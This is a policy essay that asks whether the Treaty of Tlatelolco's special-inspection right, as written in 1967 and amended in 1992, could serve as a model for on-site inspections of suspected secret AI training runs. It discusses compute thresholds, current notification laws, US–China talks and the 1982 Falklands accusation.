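# Inspections on suspicion for AI training runs: does the Treaty of Tlatelolco's special inspection carry over?

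## Training runs, registration and the kinds of inspection

An inspection on suspicion is an on-site inspection prompted by a specific doubt about whether a state is keeping an agreement. Arms control treaties have provided for such inspections since the 1960s. An early example is the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Any party that suspected a violation could originally have another party inspected, but a 1992 amendment weakened that right.

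Governments have no comparable agreement on artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might cap the size of the computations that produce the most capable AI models, or ban some of them, and the obvious way to cheat would be to run the computation at a secret site. A right to inspect on suspicion, like Tlatelolco's, is a natural candidate for dealing with that. The common objection is that AI sites are smaller than nuclear ones, easier to move and harder to distinguish from ordinary business. The strength of this objection depends first on what such a computation physically requires.

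### What a training run consumes

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model starts as a very large set of more or less random numbers. Software feeds it a batch of data, measures how far its output falls from the target, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats the process many times. For the largest models, thousands of AI chips (processors built for this work) share the job for weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers like to keep them close together. The exception that matters most to anyone trying to hide a run is decentralised training, in which several sites joined by long-distance links share the work.

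Compute is the word for computing power, or for the amount of computation done. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The total for a run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick when they count in "H100-equivalents", it is about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the run really achieves, and it is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. With utilisation at an assumed 40%, the formula gives these running times for two totals that lawmakers have used as thresholds:

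| H100 chips | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 | 2,894 (about 8 years) |
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

The choice of threshold therefore determines how hard it will be to find a hidden site. A cheat can reach 10^25 FLOP within a year on a thousand chips, but would need close to eight thousand to reach 10^26 in the same time.

An outsider can also use the formula to estimate the most computation a site could have done in a given time. Utilisation and running time are hard to establish after the fact, but the number and type of chips can be checked on site, and they set a ceiling. Even at an impossible 100% utilisation, 10,000 H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The chip's peak speed roughly doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so an inspector who wrongly assumes 16-bit could set the ceiling at half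 its true value.

Governments are worried about AI models, but compute is easier to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, gives reasons that much of the field accepts. The methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough for one party to prove anything about a model to another. Leading models cannot do without compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute occupies large buildings, so it is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects with measurable capacity, and a government can withhold them in a way that it cannot withhold a copied file. Few companies have the means to take part, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

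Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The small number of manufacturers helps with chips that have not yet left the factory, but less with chips already sold. Runs are detectable because they are large, so those near a lower threshold would be harder to detect. A quantity that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold in two years, so a fixed threshold aimed at a handful of exceptional runs will soon cover many ordinary ones.

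### Registered and unregistered sites

Here, a registered site is a data centre that its state has declared under an agreement, and an unregistered site is one that the state should have declared but did not. No such agreement exists, so neither term yet applies to any data centre.

The address of a registered site is known and its owner has consented to some form of monitoring, so inspectors check whether the number of chips and their use match what the state declared. An unregistered site has no declaration to check. Somebody must first come to suspect a particular place, then persuade or compel its government to admit inspectors.

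Most of the tools that the UN Scientific Advisory Board discussed are for checking. They include power meters that detect tampering, monitors on the links between chips, chips that can attest to the computation they have carried out, and data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Under one model the Board called promising, developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. All of these work only on hardware or companies already inside the system. The Board said they could be evaded by smuggling chips or tampering with them before they are installed under supervision, or by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. It also said experts disagree wildly about verification hardware that would hold up between states. Optimists expect production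 at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think such hardware is impossible.

Inspection on suspicion is meant mainly for unregistered sites, where inspectors have no other means of access. It can also be useful at a registered site, for instance when a state has declared a building but is thought to be lying about the work inside. At registered sites, however, monitors and regular visits offer other ways to settle the doubt.

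### The kinds of inspection

The vocabulary comes from older treaties and is less orderly than it looks. The state that asks for an inspection is the requesting party, the state on whose territory it takes place is the inspected party, and the body whose staff carry it out is the inspectorate.

A routine inspection is a scheduled or regular visit to a site that the state has declared. The pattern comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit declared nuclear plants and compare the operator's accounts with the material they find. They work under a safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA, which lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to have such an agreement.

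A special inspection is an inspection outside the routine schedule. Safeguards agreements and the Treaty of Tlatelolco both use the term, but for rather different procedures. Under a safeguards agreement, the IAEA asks for more access when it decides that what it has learned from a state is not enough. Tlatelolco as originally written allowed a suspicious neighbouring state to initiate the inspection.

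A challenge inspection is one that a treaty party can demand of another party. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. Tlatelolco's original special inspection worked more like a challenge inspection than like the IAEA procedure also called a "special inspection", so the name of an inspection right doesn't reliably show how strong it is. The term "inspection on suspicion" covers all these kinds of inspection.

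National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intelligence a state uses to check on others without entering their territory. The phrase became standard with the US–Soviet arms agreements of 1972, in which the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. Most suspicions start with evidence from these sources. A satellite image can show that a large building has gone up beside a substation, but not what the machines inside are computing. A state that wants to act on the image has to decide how much of its intelligence to reveal to get an inspection.

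### What developers and states must declare now

The clearest duty to notify is in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. Since a company usually knows its compute budget before training starts, the duty can arise before the run has finished.

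That comes fairly close to a register of large training runs, but companies send the notices to their regulator, and only for models bound for the European market. A government that trained a model for its own use and never offered it there would not have to notify anyone. The EU also has something like a register of buildings. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy use every year. The directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection, and because its purpose is to save electricity, the reports don't cover how many AI chips a site holds.

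The United States briefly went further. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also called for reports on the location and total computing power of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. An inspectorate would want this information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal statute imposes a similar duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state, but they do not have to give notice before training begins.

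No treaty obliges states to declare training runs or data centres to one another. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. Its parties agree to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use, but it does not cover national defence. Foreign governments currently learn very little from domestic notices, though a government that already collects them could pass them on under a future treaty.

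### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two states with the most advanced AI industries, began to talk about the subject in earnest in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips were off the table. When Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency", as quoted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), he meant transparency about incidents.

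*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. They were the first only of the present round, since Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In the same week as the New York talks, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more ambitious proposal to the UN Security Council. He asked for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems through which governments could verify each other's commitments. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

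The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping turned the proposal into an agreement. On 26 September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said publicly that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

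Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one official's account of a conversation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

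None of these steps creates a right of inspection. The November understanding concerns the use of AI in war and sets no limit on training that an inspector could check. The incident channel is more relevant, but the government that sends an alert chooses what to disclose, whereas inspection on suspicion lets a government check what it has been told when it has doubts. A government might one day use such a channel to ask about an unexplained building, but neither side has announced a duty to answer.

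A government that wanted such a duty, backed by inspectors, would have to settle questions that earlier negotiators fought over at length. Can any party request an inspection, or only the inspectorate? Who decides whether it goes ahead, and can the inspected party or its allies block it? What may the inspectors see once inside, and what may their hosts cover up? What happens if the inspectors are refused entry?

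## The Tlatelolco right as written in 1967 and rewritten in 1992

Under the 1967 text of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, any party could request an inspection, no committee could refuse the request, and inspectors could go anywhere connected with the suspicion. The treaty gave them much less help if they were denied entry. Under the 1992 amendment, a committee may only ask another organisation to consider an inspection.

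The treaty grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. It opened for signature in Mexico City on 14 February 1967. Its parties promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to keep nuclear weapons off their territory, whoever owns them. OPANAL, an agency in Mexico City, oversees the treaty. All the parties sit in OPANAL's General Conference, which elects five of them to a Council for four-year terms. The Council decides by simple majority, and a General Secretary runs the office.

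### The control system of 1967

Articles 12 to 16 of the original treaty, reprinted in NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty Text* (1967), set up checks ranging from paperwork to on-site inspections. Under Article 12, these had to verify that nobody was using civilian nuclear plants to help make weapons, or breaking the ban with weapons or material from abroad. The checks also covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, which the treaty allowed under conditions.

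Article 13 required each party to open talks with the IAEA on a safeguards agreement within 180 days of ratifying, and the agreement had to be in force within 18 months after that. Some parties took far longer. Peru ratified in March 1969 and concluded its safeguards agreement in August 1979, according to the tables in OPANAL's *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995).

Article 14 required each party to report every six months that nothing prohibited had happened on its territory. Article 15 let the General Secretary, with the Council's authorisation, ask a party for more information about "any event or circumstance" related to compliance. The party had to cooperate promptly and fully, and the General Secretary told all the other parties about the request and the reply.

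Article 16 allowed the IAEA to carry out special inspections under its safeguards agreements, following its own procedure. It also gave OPANAL's Council a separate power to carry them out, which any party could trigger.

To request a special inspection, a party had only to suspect that another had done something the treaty prohibited, or was about to, and to give its reasons. The treaty set no standard of proof, so a government could describe its suspicion without disclosing the intelligence behind it. The request went through the General Secretary to the Council, which under the treaty "shall immediately arrange" the inspection. The Council could discuss how to carry it out, but the text did not let it refuse.

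The right also covered "any other place" outside the suspected party's borders where someone was acting on that party's behalf. Similar wording in an AI agreement would cover a government that rented chips abroad for a banned training run, but it would not bind the country hosting the chips unless that country had also joined.

A party under suspicion could ask for an inspection of itself, and the Council had the same duty to arrange it immediately. An innocent government could therefore clear its name even if its accuser did not request an inspection.

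The party that requested an inspection paid for it, even if it was an accused party asking to be inspected itself. The Council could have OPANAL pay instead if, after reading the inspectors' report, it thought the circumstances justified that. Charging the requesting party discouraged frivolous requests, but a poor state with good grounds for suspicion also had to risk the expense.

The parties promised inspectors "full and free access to all places and all information" they might need, but only where these were "directly and intimately connected with the suspicion of violation". A request about one laboratory therefore did not give inspectors access to every military base in the country. The article did not specify who would settle disputes about what was connected. It also had nothing like managed access, the later practice of letting a host cover up equipment unrelated to the inspectors'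 question. OPANAL's staff had to keep industrial secrets confidential, but this duty did not limit what they could see.

The host government could send officials along with the inspectors, as long as they did not delay or hinder the work. Once the inspectors had reported, the Council had to send copies of the report to every party immediately. It also had to send copies to the UN Secretary-General, for the Security Council and General Assembly, and to the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that also includes the United States. Any party could then call a special session of OPANAL's General Conference, which could make recommendations.

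The right had two serious gaps. First, OPANAL had no inspectors of its own, and Article 16 left the General Conference to appoint them and write their procedures. The word "immediately" meant little until it had done both. Second, the article did not specify what would follow if a government refused entry. Its later steps all began with an inspectors' report, which a government could block by refusing entry. Other parts of the treaty let the General Conference recommend remedies for a breach and report a dangerous one to the Security Council, but OPANAL could not force entry.

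### The procedure after 1992

On 26 August 1992 the General Conference approved new versions of Articles 14, 15 and 16, along with some changes to OPANAL's dealings with other organisations. For states that accept the amendment, a suspicion now travels like this:

1. A party reports an "extraordinary" event or circumstance and asks OPANAL to look into it.
2. If the Council agrees, the General Secretary asks the suspected party for an explanation. All the parties learn of the question and the reply.
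3. The Council may send the IAEA a request to start the procedure for a special inspection.
4. The IAEA considers the request and decides what to do under its safeguards agreement with the suspected party.
5. If an inspection takes place, the General Secretary asks the IAEA's Director General for the information that he has given his Board of Governors about the outcome, and the Council passes it to all the parties.

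The 1992 amendment created at least three points at which an official body can decline to act, where the 1967 right had none. The Council can refuse to authorise the question or to forward the request, and the IAEA can decide against an inspection. The amendment also narrowed Article 15. The General Secretary could previously raise a matter himself if the Council agreed, but the new text provides for a question only when a party asks for one, and only about something extraordinary.

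Going through the Council also slows inspections. According to NTI's profile of the agency, *OPANAL*, the Council regularly meets every two months and holds special meetings when necessary. A large training run can finish within a month, so a similar body for AI could miss the entire run if it waited for its next regular meeting.

### "May" or "shall"

English versions of the amendment differ on the third step, in which the Council submits a party's request to the IAEA. The Dutch government's treaty gazette, in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot verbod van kernwapens in Latijns-Amerika* (1998), uses "shall submit", as does the Centre for International Law's *1992 Amendments to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a Singapore copy labelled "unofficial text". The English text in OPANAL's *Amendment to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (1992) uses "may submit".

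"May" is correct. Within a month of the vote, Mexico, which keeps the treaty's official text as its depositary, asked the IAEA to circulate the amendment to its members. The resulting circular, the IAEA's *Enmiendas al Tratado para la Proscripción de las Armas Nucleares* (1992), lists Spanish as the original language and has "podrá enviar" ("may send"). Mexico later registered the amendment with the United Nations. The registered version, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1995), also has "podrá" in Spanish and the equivalent "poderá" in Portuguese. The Dutch gazette has "shall" in its English text but "podrá enviar" in the Spanish text beside it, which suggests that "shall" was a translator's slip.

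OPANAL understood the clause the same way. Its 1995 memorandum explained that the agency could still request an inspection when the Council considered one necessary, which implies that the Council did not have to forward every request.

Because the text says "may" rather than "shall", OPANAL's Council can decline to send a party's suspicion to the IAEA. Three of its five members can block a request, or two if a third abstains or is absent. Article 10, which governs the Council, does not require a member under suspicion to recuse itself. According to NTI, Argentina and Brazil, which have the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, have served on the Council at the same time, along with Guatemala, Mexico and Panama.

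The difference is limited, because under either verb the IAEA receives the request only "for its consideration". A mandatory "shall" would guarantee that the IAEA hears the request, but would not restore the guaranteed inspection of 1967. A party that fails to persuade the Council can also complain directly to the IAEA if it is an IAEA member. OPANAL acknowledged this, but thought a complaint would carry more force with the Council's endorsement.

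### What the amendment removed

The new Article 16 omits the duty of full and free access. OPANAL considered that duty unnecessary because its members' safeguards agreements already required them to admit IAEA inspectors for a special inspection. Relying on those agreements made the Tlatelolco right exactly as strong as the IAEA's, and within six months of the amendment North Korea had refused the IAEA a special inspection.

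The 1992 amendment also removed the duty to send inspection reports to the UN and the OAS. OPANAL's reason was that another article preserved the parties' existing rights under the UN Charter and regional treaties. This justification is weak, because a state's right to bring a complaint to the Security Council does not ensure that the Council receives every inspection report, as the old rule did.

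The accused party also lost its guarantee of an inspection. Like any party, it can still request one, but the Council may decline to forward the request.

The amendment may also have narrowed what inspectors can look for. Tlatelolco prohibits a party from letting another country store a nuclear weapon on its territory, and OPANAL's inspectors could have searched for one. Safeguards agreements mainly cover a state's own nuclear material in peaceful use. They probably would not allow the IAEA to search a barracks for a foreign warhead, even though Article 12 still lists weapons from abroad among the things to verify. An AI agreement that used an existing inspectorate could have the same problem, because the limits of the inspectors' old mandate would still apply.

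### Why Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted the change

When the General Conference voted in 1992, the treaty did not yet fully bind Argentina, Brazil or Chile. Argentina had signed in 1967 but never ratified. Brazil had ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but by default the treaty took effect only after every state in the region had joined and the outside powers had ratified its protocols. Most states had waived those conditions and were bound at once, but Brazil and Chile had not. The strong right of inspection therefore never applied to Argentina and Brazil, whose nuclear programmes were the most likely to arouse suspicion.

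Argentina and Brazil, which ran those two programmes, were rivals. Both had spells of military rule, both learned to enrich uranium, and both stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought discriminatory because it let five powers keep their nuclear weapons. They saw inspections demanded by another party as likely to cause conflict. Under the 1967 text, Argentina could have sent inspectors into a Brazilian enrichment plant just by stating a suspicion, and Brazil could have done the same. The findings would have gone to the United Nations and the Organization of American States. An inspection might have exposed technology a government had spent years developing, but objecting to it would have made that government look guilty.

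The old Article 14 required parties to send relevant reports to the OAS. The 1992 version forbids recipients of the parties' reports from passing them to third parties without consent. OPANAL explained that this protected the parties' "strategic secrets", and that "third parties" meant countries outside the treaty. Other treaty members would still see the information, but OPANAL could not give it to the United States, for example, without consent.

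OPANAL had a more practical reason for wanting the IAEA to take over. Its 1995 memorandum said that only the IAEA could carry out a special inspection, and that the change saved OPANAL the cost of setting up an inspectorate. So after more than two decades in operation, OPANAL still lacked the staff to carry out special inspections, its most powerful tool. Money remains tight, and OPANAL's *Contribución del Organismo para la Proscripción de las Armas Nucleares* (2025) cites budget limits and the lack of a permanent headquarters.

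Argentina, Brazil and Chile proposed the amendments together, although Chile had a much smaller nuclear programme and probably less to protect. Argentina and Chile became full parties on 18 January 1994, and Brazil followed on 30 May. OPANAL attributes their decision to join mainly to the amendments.

OPANAL maintains that the amendments significantly strengthened the control system by making it simpler and more effective. The system is better for having professional inspectors and no major absentees, but a party that suspects its neighbour can no longer compel an inspection. Negotiators of an AI agreement could face the same choice between a strong inspection right and wide membership. A demanding right would be of little use if it kept out the United States and China, where a hidden training run matters most.

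### The inspectorate that Argentina and Brazil built

By 1992 Argentina and Brazil also had less need for a right to request special inspections of each other on suspicion. They had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and each had told the other about its enrichment work, Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. A joint working group met regularly from 1985. In July 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

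ABACC keeps common accounts of Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities on a regular schedule, and neither country has to make an accusation first.

In December 1991 the two countries added international checks to this arrangement by signing an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that covers nuclear material in all their nuclear activities. According to OPANAL, the IAEA takes account of ABACC's work but makes its own measurements and observations. The agreement also has a special procedure for nuclear material used to propel submarines, an option Brazil in particular wanted to keep open. OPANAL now counts ABACC as part of Tlatelolco's control system, although the original treaty did not mention it.

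The closest AI equivalent to ABACC would be a joint US–Chinese inspectorate in which each country's inspectors visited the other's data centres. ABACC shows that rivals can accept this without trusting each other completely, but it came after a decade of smaller steps. Its routine work also starts from material the two states have declared, so a comparable AI body would suit registered sites better than unregistered ones.

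### Which version binds which state

The amendment binds only the states that have ratified it, and it took effect for each state when that state ratified. Mexico was first, in September 1993. By 31 March 2000, 17 of the 32 states that were then full parties to the treaty had ratified it, according to OPANAL's *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (2000). More may have ratified it since. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026) prints the amended text as the current treaty and notes that it entered into force for each government individually.

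Two versions of the right were therefore in force at once. Ecuador and Panama were both full parties that had not ratified the new Article 16 by 2000, so on paper either could still have demanded an immediate inspection of the other. Under the usual rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the old text also governs between a state that has accepted an amendment and one that has not. Panama might therefore even have claimed the 1967 right against Brazil, which had accepted the amendment, although the agency receiving the claim would have had no inspectors.

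Practical arrangements also lagged. In late 1999, seven years after approving the amendment, the General Conference told the General Secretary to discuss with the IAEA how the revised control system should work and whether to update a 1972 cooperation agreement.

### The record of use

OPANAL's published accounts contain no case of a party requesting a special inspection under the treaty or of anyone carrying one out. The best-known accusation, over British nuclear weapons in the Falklands war of 1982, led to no inspection. OPANAL's *Memorandum of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) describes compliance with the control system in terms of the parties' reports. The agency's 2025 review of almost six decades of experience discusses the amendments at length but reports no inspection. The chronology in NTI's profile doesn't include one either.

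The lack of any record is stronger evidence that there were no inspections than that there were no requests. A government could have raised a suspicion privately and then dropped it, but an OPANAL inspection under the 1967 text would have produced a report for every party, the UN and the OAS, so it would be hard to miss. It is reasonable to conclude that no inspection took place.

We can infer little from the lack of use about whether the 1967 right would have worked. Argentina and Brazil, the two states with the most reason to suspect each other, were not bound by the treaty until after the right was rewritten in 1992. By then they already had ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency.

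OPANAL names late half-yearly reports as one of the control system's main difficulties. It blames bureaucracy rather than bad faith, because several ministries and regulators have to contribute to each report. In 2018 it introduced a voluntary standard form, and punctuality has improved. If governments are often late in reporting that nothing has happened, a late or missing entry in a register of data centres would be weak grounds for suspecting a secret training run.

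### The two versions side by side

| | 1967 text | 1992 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a request | Any party that suspects another, or a party under suspicion | Any party |
| Grounds | Stated reasons for suspecting a past or imminent violation | An extraordinary event or circumstance that bears on compliance |
| What the Council does | Must arrange an inspection immediately | May ask the IAEA to consider an inspection |
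| Who can decline to act | Nobody, on paper | The Council or the IAEA |
| Who inspects | Inspectors whom OPANAL's General Conference appoints; separately, the IAEA under its safeguards agreements | The IAEA only |
| Access | Full and free, to whatever is directly connected with the suspicion | Whatever the state's safeguards agreement allows |
| Host's escorts | Allowed if they do not delay or hinder the inspectors | No rule in Article 16 |
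| Who pays | The requesting party, unless the Council charges OPANAL | No rule in Article 16 |
| Who learns the result | All parties, the UN and the OAS | All parties |
| Parties' written reports | Parties send relevant ones to the OAS | Recipients may not pass them to third parties without consent |

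## The Falklands accusation of 1982, which led to no inspection

On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Three days later a British naval task force set out to retake them, and by mid-April Argentina was accusing Britain of breaking the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Musto found in *Tlatelolco Tested* (2015), a history based on OPANAL's archive, that no state had ever before accused another of a military violation of a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The accusation was at least partly true, since some of the British ships were carrying nuclear weapons, and the strong inspection right of 1967 was still in force. No inspection followed, mainly because neither Argentina nor Britain was a full party to the treaty.

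### The charge and the denial

Argentina complained about Britain's nuclear-powered submarines, such as HMS Conqueror, which sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano. It also complained that British ships had brought nuclear weapons into the zone, possibly to use them.

An inspection could have helped only with the complaint about weapons. Everyone knew that Conqueror ran on a reactor, and the dispute was over whether that broke the treaty. The treaty defines a nuclear weapon by its uncontrolled release of nuclear energy, and a reactor's release is controlled. Argentina answered that sinking a ship was not a peaceful use of nuclear energy. In a 1983 report, OPANAL's General Secretary concluded that nuclear-powered submarines did not violate the treaty, but that using them in this war went against the philosophy of its first article.

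Britain said little about whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. Viscount Trenchard, a defence minister, told the House of Lords on 27 April that there was "no question at all of our using nuclear weapons in this dispute". He then declined to confirm or deny that the ships carried any, calling this a long-standing practice (Hansard, the parliamentary record, *HL Deb 27 April 1982 vol 429 c778*). In December a Foreign Office minister, Lord Belstead, denied any breach. He said Britain had kept nuclear weapons out of the "territory or territorial waters" for which it was responsible in the zone, which left open whether there had been any further out to sea (Hansard, *HL Deb 21 December 1982 vol 437 c1056WA*).

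### From the April memorandum to Resolution 170

OPANAL at first took Britain's side. On 21 April 1982 its secretariat wrote in a memorandum that the treaty did not cover Argentine territory, that nuclear-powered submarines were not nuclear weapons, and that the British had brought no nuclear weapons into the theatre. Musto could not establish how the secretariat knew the last of these. The General Secretary later said that the British ambassador to Mexico had given an assurance that Britain would keep its word, but it is unclear when they spoke. According to the chronology in BBC News' *Falklands ships had nuclear arms* (2003), Royal Navy ships reached the waters off the Falklands on 22 April, the day after the memorandum.

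The General Conference first debated the matter at its regular meeting in Kingston, Jamaica, in May 1983, eleven months after the Argentine surrender. Argentina and Britain attended as observers, who could speak but not vote. The Argentine observer, Altilio Molteni, called the war the first test of the treaty's effectiveness. His British counterpart, David Edwards, replied that "at least the United Kingdom has obligations", whereas Argentina had not even ratified the treaty.

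Britain's allies supported it. The United States had written to OPANAL before the meeting to press for an outcome in Britain's favour. At Kingston it argued that the treaty's protocols did not affect the freedom of the high seas or the right of innocent passage through another state's territorial waters. France repeated Britain's legal case. Even the Soviet Union kept out of the argument, although its defence ministry's newspaper had claimed in January that HMS Sheffield, a destroyer sunk in the war, had carried nuclear weapons. The Soviet observer talked about the danger that Argentina, Brazil or Chile might build a bomb.

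None of these governments had a vote, but the Latin American and Caribbean states disagreed among themselves. Panama and Nicaragua supported Argentina. Trinidad and Tobago doubted that the conference was the right place for the dispute, and Uruguay's representative read out definitions of a nuclear weapon without reaching a conclusion. Chile, which had secretly helped Britain during the war, did not speak in the meeting but was in close contact with the British outside it.

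The result was Resolution 170, in which the General Conference resolved to "take note" of Britain's statement that it had not violated the protocols, and to "take note with concern" of Argentina's allegations. It also expressed concern that nuclear-powered submarines had fought inside the zone. The resolution made no finding on whether Britain had brought in nuclear weapons, and nobody had gathered the evidence for one. Two years later Argentina cited the resolution as proof that OPANAL had acknowledged British nuclear arms in the region, but the text does not support that.

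### Article 16 bound neither state

Under Article 16, only a party to the treaty could demand an inspection, and only of another party. Argentina had never ratified the treaty, so it could not demand one. Serrano (1992), in *Common Security in Latin America*, adds that Argentina also could not call an exceptional meeting of OPANAL's main bodies, so it had no way to force OPANAL to act during the war.

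Any full party to the treaty could have put a suspicion to the Council on Argentina's behalf. *The nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America*, by OPANAL's General Secretary, Martinez Cobo, listed 22 full parties among the 25 signatories in 1982. Panama wrote to all the signatories in March 1983 that Britain had violated "the spirit of Tlatelolco". But a request from Panama would have failed too, because Britain was not a party. The treaty is open only to states in the region, and the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd told Parliament that Britain "cannot be a party to the treaty" (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 July 1982 vol 28 c295W*).

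Britain had instead ratified two protocols written for outside powers. Under Protocol I, states with territories in the region agree to keep them free of nuclear weapons. Under Protocol II, the nuclear-armed states promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. That promise did not cover Argentina, which was not a party. Protocol I applies four of the treaty's articles to the territories, including the ban itself and the article on IAEA safeguards, but not Article 16, so Britain had not agreed to let OPANAL inspect the Falklands.

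In principle, adding one more article number to the protocol would have closed this gap. Getting nuclear-armed states to sign it would have been much harder, because inspections of their warships would end their policy of neither confirming nor denying that nuclear weapons were aboard. Brazil later pointed out that there was no reliable way to verify the nuclear powers' promises, and called for one. In 1985 the General Conference asked the Council to study the problem. The 1992 amendment didn't solve it, because the new procedure also applies only to parties to the treaty.

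A later dispute involved only one of the two obstacles. In February 2012 Argentina accused Britain of sending a nuclear-armed submarine to the islands and again invoked the treaty, according to Global Issues' *Latin America Needs to Address the Transport of Nuclear Weapons* (2012). By then Argentina had been a full party for 18 years. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2012), Argentina complained that it had asked Britain for information and that Britain had refused to supply anything that would confirm or refute the charge. Joining the treaty had given Argentina standing, but it still had no right to inspect a state that had accepted only the protocols.

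The same could happen under an AI agreement. If a major AI power joined only through a side protocol, that protocol would have to include the duty to admit inspectors, because a duty in the main treaty would not bind that state. A state that joined neither would have no duty to admit inspectors, but an outsider with good evidence could still look for a member willing to request an inspection.

### Where the zone ended

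The two sides also disagreed about where the treaty applied. The treaty defines a zone by latitude and longitude that extends far into the Atlantic, but that zone was to take effect only when every eligible state had joined and the outside powers had ratified their protocols. Until then, the treaty covered only the territory of its full parties and the territories under Protocol I.

Hurd set out the British reading of the treaty in July 1982 (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 July 1982 vol 28 c46W*). Under that reading, Britain could not deploy nuclear weapons on the Falklands and their dependencies or in the surrounding territorial waters and airspace. Beyond those limits, the treaty was not in force in the South Atlantic because some countries in the area, including Argentina, had not ratified it. Argentina's refusal to ratify therefore helped to keep the open sea outside the zone. Argentina could not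 have brought the wider zone into force alone, because Cuba had not joined the treaty and France had yet to ratify Protocol I.

OPANAL's General Secretary agreed that the islands were covered. The General Conference seems to have gone further, since Resolution 170 described the submarines as having fought "in areas falling within the geographical Zone". If inspectors had found a nuclear weapon on a ship 50 miles from the Falklands, the two governments could still have disagreed about whether it was a violation.

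It was also unclear whether the treaty allowed ships to carry nuclear weapons through the zone. *Nuclear weapon-free zones and the issue of maritime transit in Latin America* explains that Latin American governments favoured limits on such transit when they drafted the treaty, but did not include a ban.

### Weapons that changed ships

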